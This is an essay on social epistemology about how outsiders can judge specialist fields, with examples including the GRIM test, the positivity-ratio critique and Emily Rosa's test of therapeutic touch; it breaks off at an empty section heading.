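# How non-specialists can check the claims of specialist communities

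## What an outsider can and cannot check

Educated people get most of their beliefs about medicine, engineering and the distant past from specialists, and they could check very few of them. Philosophers who work in social epistemology, the study of how people get knowledge from one another, ask when such beliefs are reasonable. The question goes back at least to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose when two supposed experts contradict each other. A larger question is how anyone outside a field can tell whether the field as a whole deserves belief.

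A non-specialist, or outsider, is someone who cannot use their own opinions in a field to judge the people who work in it. The term is broader than "layperson" because it includes specialists outside their own fields, such as a cardiologist in geology or a geologist in most of physics. A specialist community is a group, such as particle physicists or fingerprint examiners, that trains, certifies and reviews its own members and makes claims that outsiders cannot check directly.

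### Why nearly everyone depends on specialists

Hardwig (1985) opened *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of them, but he would not live long enough to get it for all. He could probably never get some of it, because he had been unable to master first-year calculus and doubted that any amount of effort would give him the evidence for relativity. So an outsider who hasn't done the research may also be unable to do it, to judge someone else's results, or even to understand them.

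Scientists are themselves outsiders in almost every field. A chapter in *Society's Choices* (1995), a book on ethical decisions in biomedicine, lists the principles of aerodynamics, the role of DNA in heredity and the chemical structure of benzene as things that both scientists and the public take on faith.

Experts also depend on one another within a single field. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics article with 99 authors, which reported on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. One of the 99 told him that building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and that some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors do not know how their colleagues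 arrived at a given number in the article. All of them are experimentalists, so none could make the changes in theory that their results might call for, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig concludes that an expert is an expert partly because he so often takes the role of layman in his own field. He adds that most footnotes are appeals to authority.

Hardwig argues that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". On his account, a talented person could stop relying on any given expert, but if he tried to stop relying on all of them, he would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Hardwig therefore thinks the natural response, that a responsible person should learn enough to judge for himself, is a romantic ideal. Kant had made "think for oneself" a basic rule for avoiding error.

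Hardwig does not think that outsiders gain much independence by checking up on experts. A patient can ask other physicians which cardiologist is good, but then he relies on them instead. He might catch a few quacks by asking the right questions, but only the obvious ones. Hardwig does allow an outsider to refuse to defer when he has grounds to think that an expert is lying, covering for colleagues or protecting an interest. These suspicions matter more to outsiders than to peers, because peers can test the argument itself and will discover a colleague's bias that way.

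### How blind the reliance is

Hardwig describes the outsider as a person, B, who has good reasons to believe that a specialist, A, has good reasons to believe some proposition *p*. He insists that B's reasons are not evidence for *p*. The case for *p* gets no stronger when B learns that A has the evidence, and a chain of people vouching for one another must end with somebody who has the evidence itself.

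In his second paper on the subject, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig concludes more starkly that such trust is at least partly blind. Goldman points out that Hardwig uses the word "partially" early in that paper but later drops it and writes of blind knowledge without qualification. Kappel reconstructs the argument in *Believing on Trust* (2014). It rests on a principle of transfer, by which anyone with good grounds for thinking that a colleague has good reasons for *p* also gains good reasons for *p*. The trust is blind in that the person's belief rests on reasons only the colleague has.

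Kappel finds the principle close to harmless. In the version about knowledge, A knows *p* if A knows that B knows *p*. Nobody can know a falsehood, so B's knowing *p* implies that *p* is true. If A can draw that simple inference, A knows *p* as well. For Kappel, the difficulty is knowing that B knows *p*. Members of a large collaboration often cannot know that a colleague in another speciality did the work competently and reported it honestly. Even with no evidence that he failed to, they don't have enough evidence to know that he did. Hardwig answers that scientists in this position have "no alternative to trust", and must trust one another's character as well as skill.

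Goldman accepts much of Hardwig's argument. An outsider usually lacks the expert's premises, is badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion, and does not know most of the objections that other experts would raise. But an outsider who has none of the expert's reasons may still have different reasons for thinking that the expert's are good, or that one expert's are better than a rival's. Goldman complains that Hardwig gives this possibility too little attention.

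The complaint is slightly odd, because R\* is more or less what Hardwig's 1985 formula describes, and Hardwig says there that a belief based on it can be rational. They disagree about how much of R\* an ordinary person can get. Hardwig thinks very little, and mostly from other experts, while Goldman thinks more and illustrates this well with everyday examples. Someone sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while a stranger nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. It seems reasonable to believe the stranger. Then the listener opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. He has learned nothing about the traffic, but he no longer has a reason to believe the descriptions. Similarly, a juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how well that witness sees.

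Goldman lists five things that an outsider might use in place of the blindfold when a claim concerns quarks or the effects of a drug: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), the experts' interests and their track records. He does not think any of them is easy to use.

### Esoteric and exoteric statements

Goldman sorts the statements in an expert's argument into two classes. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and an outsider cannot establish from personal knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements are those an outsider can establish as true or false, at the time or later. Some statements are esoteric because the outsider does not know what the words mean. Hardwig's example is "a quark is a fundamental particle", which he could accept from an eminent physicist without any notion of what a quark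 is. Others are easy to understand, such as "this patient's cancer will not return", though hardly anyone can tell whether that is true.

The distinction is useful because a statement can change class when people become able to check it for themselves. Goldman's example is a sentence predicting a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. The sentence was esoteric to ordinary people in 2000, who could only guess whether it was true. On the day itself, anybody standing in a street in Santa Fe can settle it by looking up. They can then look back and see who was right before ordinary people could check.

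An untrained person cannot say which repair will fix a broken air conditioner, but he can feel whether the room gets cold after the technician has finished. He can therefore check the technician's work without having the technician's expertise. One success might be luck, so a record of successes is better evidence.

What counts as esoteric depends on the person as well as the date. A statistical claim in a nutrition paper may be out of reach for a historian but routine for an economist, even if neither knows anything about nutrition. A specialist's paper is also rarely esoteric throughout. Goldman expects esoteric statements to make up a hefty portion of the premises, but an outsider, or someone whose training he has better grounds to trust, can check the other statements immediately. They can check whether the percentages add up, whether the researchers knew which patients had received the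 drug when they assessed them, and whether the conclusion claims more than the stated result. For the esoteric statements, the outsider has to wait until events make them exoteric or find someone who is less of an outsider. Some statements may never become exoteric, such as a theory about how a language sounded six thousand years ago, which no foreseeable event will let outsiders check.

### Judging an expert and judging a community

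Goldman's paper concerns an outsider facing two rival experts. Suppose two geologists disagree about whether a homeowner's hillside will slip. The homeowner can ask which of them trained in slope stability, whose work other geologists use, and what a third geologist thinks. In each case, the homeowner relies on the judgement of geologists in general to choose between the two, and has no particular reason to doubt that judgement.

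If the outsider doubts the field itself, everything he previously relied on becomes part of what he has to assess. On Goldman's account, the established members of a field certify a trainee when she has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and accepts the propositions they consider basic facts. Her credential therefore shows that she agrees with the people who certified her. It is good evidence of her competence if they are right, but equally good evidence that she has learned their mistakes if they have been wrong from the beginning.

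Hardwig defines an expert as someone whose inquiry has been sustained, prolonged and systematic, whether or not their views are true. He argues that an expert is less likely to be mistaken than a non-expert whenever sustained inquiry is both necessary and effective for settling the question. Someone choosing between two geologists can assume that geological inquiry is effective. When a whole community is in doubt, an outsider needs to know whether its inquiry is effective at all, and Hardwig's definition doesn't settle that.

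Phrenology is the standard example of a field whose specialists lacked expertise. Grundmann's *Experts*, a later essay on how laypeople can identify experts, contrasts Ptolemy with Franz Gall, the phrenologist who judged personality from the shape of the skull. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his own time, although a schoolchild now knows things about the sun and the earth that he did not. Gall was never an expert, because no one can competently assess personality from the shape of a skull. Grundmann concludes that an expert must not only know more than the public but also meet some absolute standard of competence. One of Gall's contemporaries choosing between two phrenologists might have used every ordinary test to pick the more careful and better-read man, but would have gained nothing because neither could competently judge personality from a skull.

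Hardwig's rule of deference does not help here either. He lets the outsider raise objections but gives the experts the final say on whether those objections are any good, since only they fully understand the methods. That seems sensible when a patient disagrees with a competent doctor, but it means that someone who wonders whether a field's methods work must accept the judgment of the people who use them. Asking another member of the community only adds another person to trust, and if the methods do not work, none of these people has the evidence the outsider is relying on them to have.

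The problem can also arise in fields less hopeless than phrenology. Goldman describes a research community that competes with neighbouring sciences for money and recognition. Its members might habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders, and apply comparatively lax standards in reporting results. He says that novices will struggle to detect this, or to weigh the accusation when rival experts from outside the field make it. A bias that most members share also makes their agreement less informative. As a real case, he cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had extensive credentialing but doubtful expertise.

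Tests designed for individuals need changes before they can be applied to groups. In *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, Clark examines the criteria philosophers have proposed for judging a single scientist, asks which can be adapted to collectives, and adds new ones. Judging a community is a larger problem, but outsiders have more to examine, provided they know how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. As Goldman notes, a juror has only a few days with two expert witnesses and cannot look into their pasts. A scientific community publishes its methods, produces hundreds of results that others can sample, and exists for decades alongside other fields whose members have opinions about it.

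### What a piece of evidence is worth

The standard measure of this is the likelihood ratio: how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Writing E for the evidence and H for the claim,

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

A person updates a belief by multiplying the odds in favour of the claim by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the evidence looks. Goldman applies the ratio to testimony, treating an expert's belief in the claim as the evidence.

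As an invented example, suppose an outsider gives a new claim a one in five chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the relevant field then endorses it. If the field is careful, and endorses 80% of the true claims it considers and 10% of the false ones, its endorsement multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. The odds become 8 to 4, a probability of about 67%. If the field is lax, and endorses 80% of true claims but also 60% of false ones, its endorsement multiplies the odds by only about 1.33. The odds become 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

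Both fields recognise true claims equally often, so any difference in how strongly their endorsements support a claim comes from how often each field endorses false ones. An outsider cannot tell that rate from an endorsement, because press releases from the two fields could be identical.

The same arithmetic applies to the claim that a field's methods work. Its members would be almost as likely to hold doctorates if the methods failed as if they worked, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1 and the doctorates are weak evidence. A useful check is one that an unsound field would probably fail. Suppose 90% of sound fields and 30% of unsound ones would pass some test. A pass then multiplies the odds that the field is sound by 3. A failure divides those odds by 7, because 10% of sound fields and 70% of unsound ones would fail. Nobody knows such percentages exactly for any real test,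 but an outsider can still ask, for each piece of evidence, how often an unsound field would produce it. Quite a few pieces of evidence that look reassuring turn out to be weak for this reason.

An outsider can sensibly begin by checking methods that the community shares with other fields, such as correct arithmetic, valid proof or keeping assessors ignorant of which patients got the treatment, because these checks require the least trust in the community. Members of neighbouring fields come next, since they can judge some claims that other outsiders cannot, and they did not get their credentials from the people under examination. Insiders' testimony can follow, along with their arguments, consensus, credentials and interests, because it is easier to weigh once the outsider has some idea how readily the field endorses falsehoods. Predictions take longer to check, since somebody has to state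 them in advance and then wait until outsiders can see whether they came true. Replication, in which researchers repeat a study with new data to see whether the result recurs, usually costs the most, but it provides direct evidence about the share of a field's published findings that do not hold up, which is the figure the outsider most needs.

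## Testing the parts that rest on methods all fields share

Most specialist arguments mix steps that only specialists can check with steps that rest on rules of method other fields also accept. An outsider can separate the two by writing the argument out in order and asking who could spot an error in each step.

### Sorting an argument into steps

Suppose researchers claim, based on a trial, that a plant extract lowers blood pressure and so prevents strokes. The steps of this hypothetical trial are typical.

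| Step in the argument | Who could tell if it were wrong |
|---|---|
| The extract relaxes the walls of small arteries | Pharmacologists |
| Patients received the extract or a dummy pill by lot | Anyone who reads how the researchers drew the lots |
| The nurses who took the readings did not know which pill a patient had received | Anyone who reads the procedure |
| Average pressure fell by 6 points more with the extract | Anyone who has the data, and to some extent anyone who has the printed averages |
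| A difference that large would rarely arise by chance | Anyone with basic statistics |
| A fall of 6 points prevents strokes | Cardiologists |
| The result holds for adults in general | Anyone who notices that all the patients were men over 60 |

Comparing the extract with a dummy pill lets an outsider check whether it works without evaluating the explanation about arteries. If the two groups differ only in what they swallowed, and the group given the extract ends up with lower blood pressure, then the extract lowers blood pressure even if the explanation is wrong. Control groups and blinding are useful to outsiders largely for this reason.

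The parts of a claim that non-specialists can check are rarely fully separate from the parts that require specialist knowledge. In a trial of an extract, for example, a reader can see that the control patients got a dummy pill, but only someone who knows the extract can say whether patients could tell from its bitter taste which pill they had. Mathematics comes closest to a full separation, because mathematicians can write some proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every line.

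An argument fails if any step it depends on is wrong, so an outsider can sometimes reject an argument they mostly don't understand. Accepting one is harder, because the mistake may be in a step they had to skip.

### Impossible averages

Suppose 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the researchers report a mean of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No set of answers gives 3.47, so there is a mistake somewhere in the report. A reader can know this without seeing the answers or knowing what the question was.

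*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a routine check on the means reported in psychology articles. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". The reader multiplies the reported mean by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the same number of people and compares the result with the printed mean. In one of the paper's examples, the reported mean for 52 people is 6.28. Multiplying gives 326.56, which rounds to 327, and 327 divided by 52 is 6.29, so 6.28 is impossible. If each person's score is the average of three questions, the reader uses three times the number of people.

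The test gets weaker as samples grow. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point can occur, so a mean with random wrong digits would fail about 80% of the time. With 75 people it would fail only 25% of the time, and with 100 or more it would never fail. A correct mean always passes if the reader applies the test properly, so a pass multiplies the odds that the mean is right by 5 with 20 people, but by only 1.33 with 75. The test is stronger when applied to several means. Brown and Heathers calculate that if an article with 75 participants contained six mistyped means, the chance of all six passing would be 17.8%.

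They tried the test on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. They had to discard 189, mostly because the samples were too large or the data were not whole numbers. Of the remaining 71, 36 contained at least one mean that looked impossible, and they judged 16 to have substantial problems. They then requested the data for the 21 most worrying articles. They received data or enough detail to check nine of them, and all nine contained at least one reporting error. Most of the causes were ordinary mistakes, such as a misreported sample size, missing answers, or a spreadsheet formula that included the wrong cells. Two of the articles needed extensive corrections.

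An impossible mean doesn't show which of these things happened, but a second calculation can narrow it down. Psychologists often compare two groups with a *t* statistic, which anyone can recompute from the printed means, standard deviations and group sizes. Brown and Heathers imagine two groups of 44 whose true means are 5.36 and 4.77, giving a *t* of 2.31. If somebody types 5.63 instead of 5.36, the printed mean is impossible, and recomputing from it gives a *t* of 3.36. The mismatch with the printed 2.31 suggests a typing error. If the printed *t* had matched the impossible mean, a typing error would be much less likely.

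In one of the nine articles, Brown and Heathers mistook a score averaged over several questions for the answer to a single question, though they also found other errors in that article. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a public dispute caused by the same misunderstanding. Wisman and Shrira had reported experiments suggesting that men respond to the scent of sexually aroused women. A critic, Sakaluk, found means in their results that appeared impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each man's score combined two or three ratings, and some of those means proved possible once the calculation allowed for this. Anyone can do the division, but choosing the right number to divide by requires knowing how the researchers built the score.

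The preprint also discusses a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group. It classes two reported means, 5.67 and 5.77, as narrow failures. A total of 227 across 40 people gives a mean of exactly 5.675, which is usually rounded up to 5.68. Brown and Heathers let an exact half round either way, so they would have passed both means. The journal later retracted the trial over concerns about its data and statistics, but a critic relying only on these two means would have accused the researchers over a rounding convention.

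### The positivity ratio

Three years before the GRIM test, Brown worked on a much larger error with Sokal, a physicist, and Friedman, a psychologist. In 2005, Fredrickson and Losada had claimed that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by at least 2.9013 to 1, and languish below that ratio. They applied the figure to individuals, couples and groups of any size. By April 2013 their article had 322 scholarly citations, and the paperback cover of a popular book by Fredrickson advertised a 3-to-1 ratio "That Will Change Your Life".

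The figure came from the Lorenz equations, three equations published in 1963 as a simplified model of how fluid circulates when it is heated. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, traced it back through two earlier papers. Losada had watched 60 business teams of eight people through one-way mirrors while observers coded what they said. He counted the links between team members' behaviour, called the count connectivity, and treated it as the quantity *r* in the Lorenz equations, which measures roughly how strongly the fluid tends to circulate. He and Heaphy then gave a formula for the ratio of positive to negative remarks:

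$$\frac{P}{N} = \frac{r - i - 1}{b}, \qquad i = 16, \quad b = \frac{8}{3}$$

The solutions of the Lorenz equations become chaotic at a critical value of *r*, which depends on *b* and another constant, σ:

$$r_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\sigma(\sigma + b + 3)}{\sigma - b - 1}$$

With σ = 10, the critical value is about 24.7368. Subtracting 17 and dividing by 8/3 gives 2.9013.

A reader who accepts all of this can still ask where the constants came from. The number 16 was a starting value for a computer simulation, and starting values do not affect the long-run behaviour that Losada and Heaphy said they were describing. Saltzman, a geophysicist, picked σ = 10 in 1962 as a convenient illustration, and Brown and colleagues suggest that he might well have picked 16 if people counted in sixteens instead of tens. Setting σ to 16 produces very similar behaviour in the equations but moves the supposed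 threshold for human flourishing to 4.1655.

They also asked whether the equations applied to emotions at all. Anyone who uses equations of this type has to define quantities that change smoothly over time and justify the particular equations and constants. They also have to give reasons for thinking that the quantities develop without much outside influence or chance, and that the rate of change depends only on the present state. Alternatively, a researcher can legitimately guess the equations and show with strong data that they fit. Losada did neither. He never explained how he turned coded remarks into smooth curves, and he printed no curves from his data to compare with the model. His equations also assume that change depends only on the present state, which means that the people in the meeting effectively have no memory. The only reason he gave for multiplying two of his quantities together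 was that they interact.

Brown and colleagues needed university mathematics for much of this, and they say most psychologists are unlikely to be expert in it. So a psychologist who cited the ratio was probably a layman about the step that produced it, as Hardwig's physicists were about much of their own experiment. This presumably helps explain why the ratio lasted eight years. But readers could spot some of the warning signs without calculus. A figure with five significant digits that holds for every age and culture would be unlike anything else in the social sciences. Losada's graphs also showed the ratio of positive to negative remarks swinging repeatedly between about 10 and 50 during a business meeting.

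Brown and colleagues showed only that nobody had any reason to put a tipping point at 2.9013. Fredrickson and Losada also reported that flourishing students had an average ratio of 3.2 and languishing ones 2.3. Brown and colleagues do not dispute that a higher ratio is usually better, and they admit that they cannot prove there is no tipping point.

### The test of therapeutic touch

Practitioners of therapeutic touch move their hands a few centimetres above a patient's skin, feel for disturbances in what they call a human energy field, and try to smooth them out. By the late 1990s, supporters said more than 100,000 people had been trained in the technique, and nurses used it in at least 80 North American hospitals. An outsider could hardly have evaluated the whole theory, which drew on Indian ideas of life force and later on quantum physics, but one part of it was simple. Practitioners said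 they could feel the field, so they should have been able to tell, without looking, when a hand was near theirs. A University of Colorado panel that reviewed the evidence in 1994 found that nobody even had ideas about how to test for this.

Emily Rosa devised a test of therapeutic touch for a school science fair when she was nine. *A Close Look at Therapeutic Touch* (Rosa, Rosa and colleagues, 1998) describes the procedure. The practitioner sat behind a tall screen and put both hands, palms up, through gaps at the bottom, with a towel draped over the arms to prevent peeking. Emily flipped a coin to choose a hand, held her own hand 8 to 10 centimetres above it, and asked which of the practitioner's hands was nearer to hers. Each set had ten trials. She first tried the apparatus on seven people with no training in the technique, to make sure that body heat or moving air did not reveal which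 hand she had chosen.

Her mother and stepfather found 25 practitioners in northeastern Colorado, and 21 took part, with between 1 and 27 years of experience. In 1996, 15 of them gave 70 correct answers out of 150. In 1997, a television crew filmed 13, including 7 from the first round, who gave 53 correct answers out of 130. The total was 123 out of 280, or 44%, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing. One person got 8 out of 10, the pass mark, but scored 6 on a retest. More experienced practitioners did not do significantly better. Each round was large enough to have less than a 5% chance of missing even a modest ability, such as locating the hand two times in three.

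A reader can also check the study itself, since its design rests on shared standards. The article gives the chance of getting 8 of 10 right by guessing as 45 in 1,024, which is the chance of getting exactly 8. The pass mark was 8 or more, and the chance of that is 56 in 1,024, or 5.5%. The error doesn't change the result. Cox (2013), a statistician who had published a reanalysis ten years earlier, complained that the reported counts were inconsistent and that the statistical tests contradicted the conclusions. The totals in the text do add up, but the scores are a little lower than guessing would usually produce. The total was 123 where guessing would average 140, and guessing would miss 140 by at least that much only about one time in twenty. In the second round, the average was low enough that its 95% confidence interval excluded chance. The researchers had tested only for scores above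 chance, and scores below it are no evidence that anyone could find the hand.

Emily knew where her hand was, so only the practitioners were blinded. If she had given away its position, that would most likely have raised their scores. She might have recorded answers wrongly, and her mother was a long-standing critic of the practice, but the second round was filmed.

Before the test, the practitioners had all said that they could use the technique to help patients, and all but one were highly confident. Afterwards, some explained their results by saying that Emily's hand left a "memory" that confused them in later trials, though only 7 of the 15 first trials in the first round had been correct. Others wanted to feel her field before starting, so in the second round she let them do so and choose which of her hands she would use, and they did slightly worse than in the first.

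In Time's *Emily's Little Experiment*, Dolores Krieger, who developed the practice, objected that participants in the test sat in an unfamiliar way and that practitioners normally keep their hands moving. That is a reasonable complaint, and repeating the test with moving hands could answer it. Healing Touch International, which promoted a related technique, officially responded that sensing another person's field is "simply not a requirement", according to Science-Based Medicine's *Quackery is quackery even if it seems harmless*. *Study by Nine-Year-Old Debunks Therapeutic Touch, Stirs Controversy* (1998) reports that the group's research coordinator also said the test left out the intention to heal. But Kolata, in *Therapeutic Touch Gets Roughed Up*, reported that Krieger and other practitioners still insisted that anyone with training could easily feel the field. If practitioners do not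 need to feel it, the stage of treatment in which they look for disturbances has no obvious purpose. Healing Touch International's defence also replaces a claim that a child could test with one about intentions, which is much harder to test.

Rosa and colleagues concluded that further professional use of therapeutic touch was unjustified. Their experiment alone does not establish that, since it involved no patients. They also relied on a literature search, in which they found no well-designed study showing a health benefit. Patients might feel better because somebody is paying attention to them, as Time pointed out. But the experiment counts heavily against practitioners' explanation of why the treatment works.

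### Minimal-trust investigations

Each of these checks concerns one step. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky describes a more ambitious exercise, in which a person stops relying on anyone's judgement about a question and investigates until they can keep up with the experts on that narrow topic. This takes far more work than reading both sides of a debate. Karnofsky says 99% of what he believes still rests on some form of trust.

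Karnofsky's main example comes from the early years of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, when he helped investigate whether insecticide-treated bednets prevent malaria deaths. A review of randomised trials had concluded that nets save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Karnofsky read the review and many of the trials behind it. Some of the researchers had visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people were using the nets, which charities do not do. The most recent trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now distribute. So he and his colleagues had to find out separately how often people use nets today and whether mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide.

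Some people claimed that malaria fell wherever charities handed out nets. In at least one case, the malaria figures behind this claim were estimates from a model that assumed malaria would be lower where there were more nets. Using these figures to show that nets work is circular, and an outsider can see that without expertise in malaria. The case for nets held up fairly well, though Karnofsky remained worried about mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. He says that most such investigations of charitable programmes end in much more doubt.

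He also recommends a version that takes less effort. When one person criticises another for saying something, or summarises a source, he looks up the original and reads enough to see whether the description is fair. This doesn't require knowing who is right about the subject. He has often found such descriptions unfair, and he no longer automatically trusts claims about what somebody said, even when they come with a quotation.

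For larger subjects, Karnofsky investigates one small part in depth, looks for people who reason well about that part, and then trusts them on the rest. This partly answers Hardwig, who thought that an outsider checking experts could catch only obvious quacks. But it depends on the outsider understanding the small part correctly. Karnofsky admits that he may misunderstand it because he lacks an expert's context, and that someone who knows the subject very well may not have studied that part. So he looks for people who are thoughtful and responsive about it, whether or not they agree with him.

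### How many checks are enough

Someone who checks a few statements in a long report and finds no errors will want to know how much that shows. Suppose a share *p* of the statements are wrong. One statement chosen at random is right with probability 1 − *p*, and 20 are all right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

If more than about 14% of the statements were wrong, 20 random checks would all come up clean less than one time in twenty. A clean run of 20 therefore rules out an error rate above about 14% with 95% confidence, but not a lower one. A report in which one statement in 20 is wrong would pass all 20 checks 36% of the time. Lowering the limit to 5% takes about 60 clean checks, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean checks.) If one of the 20 checks finds an error,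 the limit rises to about 22%.

The calculation assumes that the checker chose statements at random. The easiest way to do this is to number every checkable statement and let a random number generator pick. If he starts with the statements that look suspicious, he may find errors faster, but he can no longer estimate how common errors are. The calculation also assumes that he recognises every error. If he would notice only four out of five, the limit after 20 clean checks is about 17%.

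Errors also tend to cluster within articles, because a careless author makes several. To learn about a field, it is therefore better to check one statement in each of 20 randomly chosen articles than 20 statements in one article.

Checking some of a field's statements gives a reader no direct evidence about the ones he can't check, which may well be less reliable. Reviewers and rivals can also check arithmetic, so authors have a reason to get it right, but an assumption that everyone in the field shares may never face a challenge. A phrenologist could measure skulls to the millimetre and average the results perfectly. A reader who checked 300 of his sums would learn that he was good at arithmetic, but not whether skulls reveal character. The parts a reader can check may also be less reliable than the rest. Psychologists know far more about questionnaires than about fluid dynamics, so the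 mathematics behind the positivity ratio was probably a poor guide to the quality of their ordinary work.

An outsider can reduce this problem by choosing checks close to the field's central claim. Therapeutic touch rested on practitioners' ability to feel the energy field, so their failure to feel it mattered more than any number of wrong percentages in its journals would have.

### What a failure or a pass shows

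An impossible mean shows that either the number or the description of how the researchers obtained it is wrong. If an article contains several such means, a reader has reason to doubt its other numbers too. The failure of the positivity ratio discredited three papers, because two later ones had built on Losada's first. It did not show that mathematical models have no place in psychology, and it did not affect research on emotions that never used the equations. The therapeutic touch result bears on a whole practice, because practitioners everywhere claimed the ability that the 21 tested in Colorado failed to show. But Emily Rosa herself said that somebody should repeat the test before treating it as definitive.

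Blaming a field requires evidence about how often its work fails and what its members do about it. Brown and Heathers found apparent errors in half of 71 articles, which is a high rate, but they could test only articles with small samples and whole-number data, and many of the errors were minor. An outsider would also want the same figure for similar articles in a field such as nursing or economics before deciding that psychology is unusually careless. The positivity ratio gathered hundreds of citations before anybody challenged its mathematics in print, which counts against psychology. It counts somewhat in the field's favour that *American Psychologist*, which had published the original claim, also published the refutation.

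Passing a test is stronger evidence the more likely the test was to catch an error. Any mean from a sample of 200 will pass the GRIM test, so passing at that sample size is no evidence that the mean is correct. Reporting a control group and blinding is also weak evidence, since a field can adopt both in form only. By contrast, if the therapeutic touch practitioners had found the hand in 250 of the 280 trials, luck could not have explained it, and sceptics would have had to accept that the practitioners were sensing something. The sceptics could still have asked whether it was an energy field or just the warmth of a child's hand, and whether sensing it did patients any good.

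## Finding neighbouring fields whose members can judge the work

After an outsider has checked the arithmetic and the blinding, some steps in the argument still take specialist knowledge to judge. People in neighbouring fields can judge some of these. A pharmacologist can tell a cardiologist that a drug is unlikely to work in the way he supposes, even if she couldn't run a heart clinic. The outsider may not follow her reasons any better than his, but cardiologists didn't train her, so she is less likely to share their mistakes.

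### Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, asks how scientists can share any opinion about what counts as good work when none of them soundly understands more than a tiny fraction of science. He answers that each scientist can usually judge an area somewhat wider than their own, including parts of other people's specialities. A physicist might be able to judge some chemistry, a chemist some biochemistry, and a biochemist some medicine. Scientists who can judge the same area come to agree about the quality of the work in it. Each scientist belongs to several of these overlapping groups, so the agreement spreads from one group to the next until common standards hold "all the way from astronomy to medicine", even among scientists who can't read each other's papers.

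On this account, each scientist holds only a fragment of scientific opinion and endorses the rest at second hand. This resembles Hardwig's chain of people vouching for one another, except that each person can check part of the next person's work.

The standards cover a paper's merit, which includes more than its truth. Polanyi lists plausibility, scientific value and originality, and he counts the interest of the subject as part of scientific value. A neighbour who praises a paper may therefore mean only that it is interesting, so an outsider deciding whether to believe it should ask about its plausibility and accuracy.

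Neighbours may also reject a claim without saying so in print. In June 1947, the distinguished physicist Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms transferring energies of up to a hundred electron volts to a metal wire. Polanyi says this would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission, if true. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the results or thought them worth repeating. Polanyi thinks they missed nothing by ignoring them. But an outsider who looked for a rebuttal in the journals could easily have mistaken the physicists' silence for acceptance.

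Physicists rejected Rayleigh's results because they clashed with what physicists already believed. Polanyi admits that scientific opinion is sometimes wrong and can suppress original work for a time. He accepts this risk because he thinks cranks would otherwise swamp the journals. His argument shows only that scientists in neighbouring fields can judge one another's work, and he does not measure how often they do.

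### Gaps between fields, and people who can talk about them

In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell blamed the "ethnocentrism of disciplines" for "a redundant piling up of highly similar specialties leaving interdisciplinary gaps" (quoted in CASTAC's *Academography and Disciplinary Ethnocentrism*, 2017). *In Defense of Disciplines* (Jacobs, 2021) reproduces the two diagrams Campbell used. One shows specialties bunched into disciplines with empty space between them. The other shows his ideal, in which specialties overlap like the scales of a fish. *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge* (Hodgson, 2022) summarises him as wanting narrow specialties that cross the boundaries between disciplines. He did not want everybody to become a generalist.

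According to Jacobs, Campbell hedged about the gaps almost immediately. He allowed that researchers might merely neglect them, or might work on them while ignoring one another's contributions. Nissani, in *Ten Cheers for Interdisciplinarity*, thinks the historical record may even show the opposite, because researchers eventually take up promising questions between fields. One of his examples is the search for extraterrestrial life, which involves both astronomy and biology.

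Clusters of fields probably matter to an outsider as much as the gaps between them. A field in a gap may have no useful neighbours, while a field in a cluster can appear to have ten independent neighbours when it really has one or two. If the same departments trained everyone in the cluster, its members are likely to share blind spots. The best-informed neighbours are often the least independent, so it helps to ask a close neighbour about details and a more distant one about assumptions the whole cluster shares.

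The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans add people who do not practise a field but can talk about its work as practitioners do. They call this ability interactional expertise, and the ability to do the work contributory expertise. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists over a long time. Collins had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, and in a test published in 2006 he and one of those physicists answered the same written questions. Nine other specialists compared the answers. Seven could not tell which were Collins's, and two thought he was the physicist.

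Some science journalists, grant managers and patients probably have this ability, and they can often explain a dispute better than the people in it. But Collins's judges were physicists in the field, so the test measured whether he sounded like them. Someone who spent enough years among astrologers could pass the same test in astrology. A fluent non-practitioner can help an outsider learn what a community believes and where it disagrees, but fluency is weak evidence that the community is right.

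### A procedure for consulting neighbours

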